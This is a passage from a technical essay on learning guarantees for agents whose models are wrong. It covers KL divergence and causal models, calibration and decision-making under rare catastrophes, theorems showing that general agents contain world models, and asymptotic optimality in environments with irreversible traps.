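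A model that has the causes wrong can even be closer to the truth than one that has them right. Suppose a third model correctly includes rain as the cause of a wet lawn, but sets the chance of a wet lawn at 80% on rainy days and 20% on dry ones. Its divergence is about 0.05 bits per day, which is larger than the backward model's. After 1,000 days, a Bayesian choosing between the two would typically favor the backward model by odds of quadrillions to one.

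Now somebody turns on a sprinkler. The chance of rain is still 50%, as the third model predicts, but the backward model predicts 90%. An agent that only watches the lawn may never notice the mistake, but one that can turn on the sprinkler needs a model that also accurately predicts the effects of doing so.

O'Donnell and colleagues therefore add a switch for each variable, which either leaves the variable alone or forces it to a particular value. They calculate the KL divergence over the switches and the original variables together. On days when someone forces the lawn to be wet or dry, the backward model has a divergence of about 0.74 bits and the third model has none. If someone does this on more than about 7% of days, the third model is closer to the truth overall. The definition doesn't specify how often each switch should be on, as O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent would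 have to choose the frequencies to suit the actions it expects to take.

This calculation requires the true model, which an agent doesn't have. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Wildberger, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure based on data from several environments. The agent has to know which variables were interfered with in each environment, but it doesn't have to know the true causes or interfere itself. The measure tests a model only on the variables that were left alone. When the sprinkler is on, the backward model predicts rain 90% of the time, but it rains in 50% of the records, so the model's score gets worse. Under certain conditions on the environments, only the true causal model has a score of zero. One assumption is that any hidden common causes stay fixed within each environment.

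*A Ladder of Causal Distances* (2020) defines separate distances for observations, interventions and counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. Two models can agree on the first two and differ on the third. Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would have stayed ill and prevent the other half from recovering. A randomized experiment can't distinguish these cases, though the difference matters to a patient who took the drug and didn't recover. An agent that only chooses between treating everyone and treating nobody doesn't need to know which case is true.

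Predicting the effect of every intervention correctly would amount to finding the true causal model. With ten yes-or-no variables, each of which the agent can leave alone, switch on or switch off, there are 59,049 combinations. An embedded agent can try only a few of them, and which of its false models counts as closest to the truth may depend on which combinations it tries.

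## Whether good predictions lead to good decisions

Most relative guarantees limit how badly an agent predicts, but its safety depends on what it does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI keeps its guarantee on predictive loss even if none of its hypotheses is true, but all existing optimality results for its actions assume that one of them is true. This matters because the model that predicts best may recommend a much worse action than another model would.

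### A rare catastrophe

Suppose an action always gains 1 unit but has a 0.001 chance of causing a loss of 10,000. Its expected value is 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent should refuse it and get zero. The agent also forecasts an unrelated, harmless event with a probability of 0.5. It has two incorrect models.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of harmless event | KL divergence from truth | Value of acting |
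|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |
| Model A | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.006 | +0.99 |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.020 | −9 |

With natural logarithms, the two divergences are

$$D_A = 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.006$$

$$D_B = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020$$

Model A understates the risk by a factor of 1,000, but this error raises its log loss only when a catastrophe happens. Model B's small error about the harmless event raises its log loss slightly in every round. A is therefore closer to the truth by this measure, but an agent that trusts it will act and lose 9 units a round on average.

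A Bayesian that starts with equal weights makes the right decision at first, because it refuses to act as long as B has more than about 10% of the weight. After roughly 100 records with no catastrophe, it switches to acting. After 1,000 records that include one catastrophe, the odds in favor of A are typically about 2 million to 1. Its log loss is never more than one bit worse than the better model's.

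In this case the agent could weight the two forecasts separately, using A's forecast for the harmless event and B's for the catastrophe. But it would have to know that the two events are unrelated, and most models can't be separated into independent parts this easily.

### Fitting the model to the decision

A defender of relative guarantees can reply that the agent minimized the wrong loss. A Gibbs posterior, for instance, can use the loss from decisions instead of log loss. If we score each model by the results of the action it recommends, A averages −9 and B averages zero, so B scores much better.

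*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. In one example, a shop must decide how much stock to order, and pays for both unsold goods and unmet demand. It can fit a model of demand by maximum likelihood, which tends toward the KL-closest model, and then place the order that is best under that model. Or it can pick the model whose orders would have cost least on past days. The second method has lower regret when the models are wrong enough, but the first can do better when they are nearly right. The difference depends largely on how much more the decision based on the KL-closest model costs than the best decision obtainable from any model in the class. In the catastrophe example, that gap is 9 units.

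With unlimited data and a false class of models, the shop may not need a model. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that the regret from choosing the order that would have been cheapest in the past then shrinks to zero, while the regret of both model-based methods may not. All three methods assume that the shop can work out what any order would have cost on any past day.

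In experiments on transport problems, *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) found that a method with worse predictions made better decisions when the models had the wrong form. But decision losses are hard to minimize directly, so programmers often minimize a more convenient substitute. *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization* (2024) gives an example in which a popular substitute fails because the class of models is wrong.

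### Safe for one use and unsafe for another

An agent with many purposes would need many such models. It could instead keep one probability distribution and record which uses that distribution is good for. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) calls a distribution safe for a prediction if the prediction turns out as well, on average, as it would if the distribution were true.

Suppose a shop knows that 90% of its deliveries arrive on time, but has no idea whether its two drivers differ. If it considers every possibility consistent with the 90%, then once it learns who is driving today, it can only say that the chance of an on-time delivery is somewhere from 0% to 100%. Statisticians call this dilation. The shop could ignore the driver and keep saying 90%, but whether that is safe depends on how it uses the figure. Suppose it charges customers $1 for a promise to pay $5 if their delivery is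 late. Using the 90% figure, it expects to earn 50 cents a delivery. If it sells the promise with every delivery, it will earn that on average, however much the drivers differ. But if it sells the promise only on one driver's days and that driver is always late, it loses $4 each time.

As in infra-Bayesianism, the agent's credal set must contain the truth, which here only requires the overall figure of 90% to be right.

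Even a distribution with a good statistical guarantee may be unsafe to bet on. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity with bell-curve noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and centers a bell curve of the same width on each reading. Her 95% intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time. Someone offers her a bet that costs $1 and pays $2 if the quantity is positive, and she accepts whenever the probability under her curve is above one half. If the quantity is −1, she accepts about 16% of the time and loses $1 each time.

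In these terms, model B is safe for deciding whether to act but unsafe for betting on the harmless event, and the reverse is true of model A. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a statement of its safe uses, but concedes that his current formulation is too complicated for this to be realistic.

### What calibration guarantees

Calibration is one kind of safety, and it has a direct connection to decisions. Swap regret is how much better an agent would have done, on average, if it had replaced each of its actions with some other action every time it took it. Let $r(p)$ be the agent's action when the forecast is $p$, $U$ its utility and $y$ the outcome. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, write it as

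$$\sup_{\sigma} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\sigma(r(p)),\, y) - U(r(p),\, y)\,\big]$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all ways of swapping actions. If it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 80% and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, someone who carries an umbrella only on the first kind of day can't gain by leaving it at home on those days or by taking it on the others. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event are calibrated if and only if acting on them leaves no swap regret in any decision of this kind.

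Model A fails this test because an agent that swapped "act" for "refuse" would gain 9 units a round. Since a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the world, the guarantee doesn't require a true hypothesis. This is probably the best answer to the catastrophe example.

The guarantee covers only what the agent can do with the forecasts it has, so an uninformative forecaster can still satisfy it.

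Calibration is also hard to check. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, someone with hindsight could replace each forecast in any finite record with what actually happened, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster seems to have made large mistakes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the forecasts only with simple adjustments of them, such as those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full comparison but have the agent round its forecasts before acting, so that it treats 31.4% and 31.7% alike. They prove that their measure then limits swap regret in every decision with bounded payoffs, and that the measure can be estimated from a sample at nearly the best possible rate.

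### Calibration for a list of decisions

When there are many possible outcomes, full calibration can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with their number. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for less. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if the average loss an agent calculates from the forecasts equals the average loss it will actually have:

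$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\big]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast $\hat{p}(X)$, and $Y$ is the real outcome. The equation must hold for every loss $\ell$ in the set and every decision rule $\delta$ that is optimal for some loss in the set.

Suppose the forecast is a 10% chance of rain on half of all days and 30% on the rest, but it rains on 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% never takes one. She expects to get wet on 20% of days and does, so for her the forecasts are decision calibrated.

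An agent whose own loss is in the set can't do better by using a rule designed for another loss in the set, and it knows in advance how much it will lose on average. Zhao and colleagues tested this on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, with a hospital that had to choose whether to treat. Before their correction, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied. Afterward the two nearly matched. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly. The main benefit was that the hospital knew what losses to expect. This also matters for safety, because an agent that foresees a large loss can decline to act. These expected losses are averages across patients, so the hospital can't promise any one patient a low expected loss.

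*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result. Its agent considers every possible world consistent with what it knows about the forecaster's calibration, and picks the policy with the best worst case, much as an infra-Bayesian agent would. If the average outcome matches the average forecast separately for each recommended action, the best policy is to trust the forecasts. An agent that knows less should be more cautious. For example, if it knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all days, it should ignore the daily figures and act on the overall average. In a test on staffing for a bicycle-sharing scheme, a cautious policy of this kind lowered average utility from 0.474 to 0.463 in ordinary conditions, but raised it from 0.393 to 0.412 in the conditions worst for an agent that trusted the forecasts.

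### Decisions nobody listed

The person with the umbrella may later buy an expensive coat and start taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. With the same forecasts as before, she will then take it on the days when it rains 10% of the time and leave it at home on the days when it rains 30% of the time, which is the opposite of what she should do.

The forecaster could try to cover every decision in advance, but Zhao and colleagues prove that this amounts to full calibration, which requires an enormous amount of data. They show that covering only decisions with a limited number of actions requires far less data. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is still computationally inefficient, which is a serious problem for an embedded agent.

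A weaker guarantee can cover decisions about yes-or-no events that weren't listed in advance. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains that every decision problem with bounded payoffs corresponds to a proper score, so a forecaster that does well on all bounded proper scores serves every such decision. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes one such measure, U-calibration. If its value is low, any agent that trusts the forecasts does nearly as well as it would have by always taking the best single action. This is useful to someone who would otherwise take the same action every time, such as never carrying an umbrella, but it doesn't rule out swap regret.

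### Losses too rare to measure

Real forecasts are only approximately calibrated, and the guarantees allow errors in proportion to the possible losses. In the catastrophe example, model A predicts a gain of 0.99, but the agent loses 9. The error of 9.99 is just under 0.1% of the largest loss, so A would pass for this decision under a tolerance of 0.1%. Bairaktari and colleagues scale all utilities to between 0 and 1, which makes A's swap regret only 0.0009.

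Data on past decisions may not help either. A set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, and in that case acting appears to have gained 1,000 units. An agent that chose its model by decision loss would then choose A too. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb argues more generally that calibration on yes-or-no events matters little to a business whose payoffs are severely skewed.

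*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews ways to check whether a recommendation survives small changes to the model, including changes measured by KL divergence. Model A's recommendation would fail such a check, because raising its risk to 1 in 10,000 would make the action worthless while changing the model by a KL divergence of only about 0.0004. But almost any action could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so an agent that relied on this check would need some reason to limit how far the model could be wrong.

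Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk is the risk given that the calculation is sound. Suppose model A puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The total risk is then about 0.1%, or 1,000 times the model's figure. An agent that reasoned this way would refuse to act. But it would need a way to estimate the 1% and the 10%, which concern worlds that its models don't describe.

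### Actions the agent never takes

The formula for swap regret compares actions under the same outcome $y$. That makes sense for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, and for the shop, which can calculate what a larger order would have cost if it knows how many customers came. But a doctor who prescribes one drug doesn't see how the patient would have responded to the other.

An agent can therefore stay wrong about actions it avoids, as the gambler did who never tried the better slot machine. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves that a learner's beliefs concentrate on the models closest to the truth when each action is weighted by how often the learner takes it, so errors about an action it never takes don't count. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) therefore calls a class of models correctly specified only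 if a single model in it is right about the results of every available action.

The same problem arises in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each available action and someone then chooses among the actions. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the chooser always takes the action with the best forecast, traders may gain by misreporting their beliefs, whatever scoring rule the market uses. If a trader wrongly predicts that an action would be a disaster and the chooser therefore avoids it, the prediction is never tested. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) reports that ordinary scoring rewards honesty reliably only if the chooser picks partly at random and gives every action some chance. In the catastrophe example, an agent that acted in one round out of 100 would lose 0.09 units a round on average and would wait about 100,000 rounds for its first catastrophe.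 If it could not recover from that loss, the observation would come too late to be useful.

### What would settle the question

A theorem could settle much of the dispute in favor of relative guarantees if it showed that an agent with limited computing power can keep its regret low on decisions nobody listed in advance, using only the results of actions it was safe to take. The theorem would have to measure regret in actual units of loss and include rare, large losses. A proof that this always requires roughly as much data or computation as learning the true probabilities would count heavily in favor of truth-tracking. Existing results prove neither claim, but they give strong guarantees for listed decisions with moderate stakes and visible outcomes.

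Researchers could test how much the gap matters in practice by training two agents with the same amount of compute, one for low log loss and the other for decision calibration on a fixed list of tasks. They could then give both agents new tasks in which a few mistakes would be very harmful. If the second agent did well only on the listed tasks, its designers would have to predict which decisions it would later face. That is feasible for a hospital choosing between two treatments but much harder for a general-purpose assistant.

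## Whether competence at many goals requires an accurate world model

Nobody can list every decision a general-purpose assistant will face. That would matter less if achieving low regret on a wide enough range of goals required an agent to learn an accurate model of the world, because the two standards would then be nearly equivalent.

According to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But the theorem's definition of a model is so weak that an agent can qualify even if it takes the same action in every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a much more substantial result in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

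### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of these transition probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. Each step specifies states or actions that must occur now, next or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$ if its chance of achieving each one is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal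 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out transition probabilities with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This holds regardless of how the agent works internally. Even if its designers trained it by trial and error and never gave it a model, its policy still contains the information.

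### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. We give a robot the goal of pressing a red or blue button and then pushing the door 25 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than $k$ times. The button adds one step to the goal and each push adds two, so the depth is 51.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens once it has pressed a button, so its choice shows which result its policy treats as more likely. The probability that the door opens at most six times is 34%, and the probability that it opens at most seven times is 51%, so an optimal robot presses blue when $k$ is 6 and red when $k$ is 7. Someone who sees the robot switch to red at 7 can estimate the door's probability of opening as 7/25, or 28%.

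A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could also press blue when $k$ is 7, because a 49% chance of success is more than nine-tenths of 51%. It would then switch at 8, which would give an estimate of 32%. At 6 or 8, pressing the wrong button would lower its chance of success by more than the failure rate allows. More pushes narrow the range of possible estimates further, and repeating the procedure for every transition gives a complete model.

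Myopic agents are an exception because they never face a choice of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent optimal at every goal about the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Suppose two switches are equally likely to turn on a lamp. An agent that wants the lamp on can use either switch, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. If one switch worked better, the agent's choice could show that, but not how often either switch works.

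### Rare dangers

For goals up to depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator in the bound is 50 × 0.9 = 45. The largest possible errors for a transition with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.001 are then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{45}} \approx 0.105 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}{45}} \approx 0.0067$$

The second error is smaller in absolute terms, but it is more than six times the probability being estimated. An event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 97.5% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so under the goals in the proof, the robot bets that it won't happen. It would make the same bet if the event were impossible or had a chance of 1 in 40, so the procedure estimates all three probabilities as zero.

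Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a suboptimal agent, or one with a limited horizon, may not need to learn some improbable transitions. An agent could therefore understate the risk of a catastrophe by a factor of 1,000, like the model in the earlier example, and still perform perfectly on these goals.

Other goals might reveal the mistake. Suppose the world also contains a fair coin, and the agent can achieve a goal either by producing the rare event on its first attempt or by flipping 11 heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. An agent that thought the event had a one-in-a-million chance would choose the coin and halve its chance of success. It would exceed the permitted failure rate, so the theorem's assumption is stricter than it looks. But few people would train or test an agent on goals that almost always fail, and noticing the difference would take many thousands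 of attempts.

The recovered model can also leave out causes. If rain and a wet lawn are parts of the same state, the transition probabilities don't show which causes the other. An agent could achieve every goal as well as possible while believing that wet lawns cause rain. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents need causal knowledge to adapt to changes in their environment, but it doesn't cover agents that only take on new goals.

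### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

| Steps of experience | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
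| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 100 they made almost no difference. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience, which further questioning can't correct.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure recovered fairly accurate models on average. This is encouraging for inspecting agents through their behavior. However, these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. It does not show that agents trained without one will acquire it. The average error of 0.031 is also 31 times the probability of a 1-in-1,000 event.

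### Weaker assumptions

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent never randomizes, sees the whole state, and does well on every goal. Researchers relaxed these three assumptions in 2026.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choices if the failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin to choose its button and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer would learn nothing from its choices. The new bound is looser, so in the depth-51 example the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for the even chance, and from 0.0067 to about 0.07 for the 1-in-1,000 chance.

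Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The two alternatives in the door example cover more than 33 million possible orders of successes and failures, but goals with only two sequences are enough, such as two openings in a row or five failures in a row.

His result for partly hidden worlds is stranger, because it applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart. The goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door 25 times, and it may never know whether it succeeded. But its policy must still reflect the door's true probability for it to choose the right button. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counts for less.

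Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over the test goals. In a fully observed world, the average error is then at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\text{average regret}}{c} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of attempts in each goal, and $t$ and $c$ depend on how clear-cut a bet must be to count as informative. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the average error can be as low as about 0.05. This assumption is much more realistic, but it gives less protection against any single mistake. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so an error of 0.5 about one of them adds only 0.00025 to the average.

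For partly hidden worlds, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. An agent with low average regret must usually choose the right side when the odds are clearly uneven. Its bets don't reveal the odds themselves, because it would bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. They can be estimated if the agent must also choose between betting on each event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, an optimal agent's choices locate its probability to within five percentage points. Because the lowest lottery has a 5% chance of winning, these choices don't distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from no risk.

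An agent in a partly hidden world also needs memory. Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings with identical lobbies, and the elevator is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a robot that does nearly as well as possible in both must enter the lobby with a memory that distinguishes the two buildings. It needn't remember differences that never change the best action, such as the elevators' speeds. To recover the dynamics from the robot's memory, we would have to assume that it can evaluate extra goals designed to test its predictions.

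How much the agent must know therefore depends on which goals we set. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. If all environments with $n$ states and $m$ actions are equally likely beforehand, the agent's policy contains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about its environment. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, although a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the original theorem are unnatural, and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modeling individual transition probabilities.

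### A world larger than the agent

The original theorem puts no limit on the number of states, so the world can be much larger than the agent. But an agent inside the world can't observe the full state, which includes its own memory. It could treat a rough summary as the state, but the chance of moving from one summary to another may then depend on details the summary leaves out, or change over time. The theorem also rules out traps, since the agent must be able to return to the door for another push.

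Uniform competence is a demanding requirement. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it fails more often than that. Small shortfalls can compound quickly. If an agent has 99% of the best possible chance of success at one step, and a goal repeats that step 500 times, its overall chance is less than 1% of the best possible.

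Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If an agent has a low failure rate on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its choices reveal that transition's probability accurately, whatever the agent does elsewhere. In one test with goals of depth 100, their error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. They also built a 625-state maze, where the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

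This is a more plausible picture of a small agent in a large world, with accurate knowledge in some places and little in others. However, the certification needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or records. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a danger only if people have already measured that danger. Lu and colleagues prove that outside the certified transitions, a false model can make an incompetent agent's behavior look competent.

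### Which optimum the agent must match

The main difficulty with using the theorem to unite the two standards is how it defines failure. A relative guarantee compares a learner with the best hypothesis in its class, but the theorem compares the agent with the best any policy could do in the real environment, which is how well someone who knew every transition probability would do.

Suppose the robot has only two hypotheses about the door, that it opens on 20% of pushes or on 60%. It actually opens on 30%, so the first hypothesis predicts better and leads to fewer wrong choices of button overall. A robot that follows the first hypothesis has no regret relative to its class, but when $k$ is 5, it presses red and succeeds 19% of the time, whereas blue would have succeeded 81% of the time. Its failure rate on that goal is about 76%.

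Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that doesn't assume the agent succeeds in the real world. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not the model is true. For this robot, the procedure would return about 20%.

Low regret relative to a class of policies would amount to real competence if the class contained a policy that was nearly optimal for every goal. But the theorem implies that such a policy would contain an accurate model of the more common transitions, so an agent that can't learn or store that model can't have the policy.

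The theorem is therefore better evidence that truth matters than that relative guarantees are enough. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents can have a low failure rate on long tasks only in domains where they can feasibly learn the dynamics. In other domains, they expect that an agent will have to do some of its learning while performing the task, only as fast as the environment allows.

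## Whether any learning guarantee survives irreversible mistakes

An agent that learns while performing a task has to survive its mistakes. A trap is a state from which an agent can never return to good performance, or an action that leads to such a state. A car crash is a trap because good driving afterward can't make up for it.

### Two untried actions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest case Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One permanently sets the reward in later rounds to 1 and the other permanently sets it to 0, and the agent has no information about which is which.

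Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability $p$ and lives for $T$ rounds. Its expected regret is $p(T-1)$ if the first action leads to Hell and $(1-p)(T-1)$ if the second does. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these is $(T-1)/2$ or more, which is about 500,000 over a million rounds. Learning theorists want regret to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round shrinks toward zero. No agent can guarantee that here. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same argument with a nearly identical pair of worlds.

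Having the truth among its hypotheses doesn't help the agent. If it gives each of the two worlds a weight of 1/2, it will know for certain which world it is in after one action, with a total log loss of one bit. This fully meets the standards for prediction, but by then the agent may be in Hell. Choosing by the worst case over a credal set doesn't help either, because both actions have the same worst case.

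Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming the agent can always get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it to its starting point after each episode. An embedded agent can't count on either. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with the best policy on the states it reaches. In Hell, every action yields nothing, so an agent that went there does as well as possible in every later round and counts as a success by this measure of regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, across broad enough classes of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

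### Doing well in the end

Some researchers have asked for less than sublinear regret. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest expected future reward, discounted for delay, that any policy could get in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be what the agent's own policy $\pi$ will get. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, with probability one,

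$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time approaches zero, even if the gap itself does not. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another one time in three. A weakly optimal agent can still play the worse machine in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but a strongly optimal agent's probability of playing it must approach zero.

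Both definitions compare policies from the agent's current position, so an agent in Hell satisfies them too. Even so, strong asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy has it, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. But an agent that randomizes can explore less and less without ever stopping. If it explores with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, it will explore about 14 times in the first million rounds and about seven more times by round one billion. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) used randomized exploration to construct the first strongly asymptotically optimal agent, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The proof assumes that the true environment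 is among those the agent considers and that the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted.

### What curiosity does to the agent

A year later, the same researchers gave a strong reason not to want such an agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. They prove that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then every event, with probability one, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of action would cause it with at least some fixed probability, such as 1%.

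The theorem is named for the destruction of the agent. Either something destroys the agent, or the agent ends up with no opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot would have to lose many ordinary abilities to reach that state.

Suppose the agent pulls a lever three times and then never again. Some other computable world is identical to the true one, except that a fourth pull there brings the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never makes that pull, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it could get the maximum reward at any time by pulling the lever, but it goes on getting less, and the gap doesn't close because the true world contains no heaven. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second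 world, although the definition requires this in every computable world.

So a strongly optimal agent never stops pulling the lever, or trying anything else it could do in a situation that keeps recurring. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is less than 1%. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents and events that remain accessible in a fixed share of rounds.

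Cohen and colleagues would agree with the obvious objection that nobody sensible would care about a world in which the fourth pull of a lever leads to paradise. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. They take the theorem as evidence that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world. Oesterheld and colleagues' standard of promises and tests seems to have the same fault, because its tests never stop. But an agent that leaves some possibilities untested needs a reason to ignore them, and that reason has to come from its prior.

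### Weighing the risk by the prior

A Bayesian agent treats exploration as a gamble. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 every round, and an untried one leads to Heaven with probability $p$ and to Hell otherwise. The untried action is worth $p$, so the agent tries it only if $p$ exceeds 0.5.

An agent of this kind can explore at first and later stop. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. The agent starts with a 50% chance on "never" and a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1. One early attempt raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries again in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the second action will ever give 1 falls to about 1%, and the agent then expects more reward from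 staying with the first action than from trying the second again.

This is reasonable behavior if the probabilities are reasonable. AIXI's depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and Leike and Hutter show how much that choice can matter. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of zero forever once the agent does anything else. They then mix this environment with the original prior:

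$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu_{\text{hell}} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Leike and Hutter call the mixture $\xi'$ dogmatic, though it still gives weight to every computable environment, as the original prior does. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobeying $\pi$ leads to Hell, so it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from disobeying. If $\pi$ is to do nothing, and the agent expects 2% of the maximum reward from following it, the agent will go on doing nothing.

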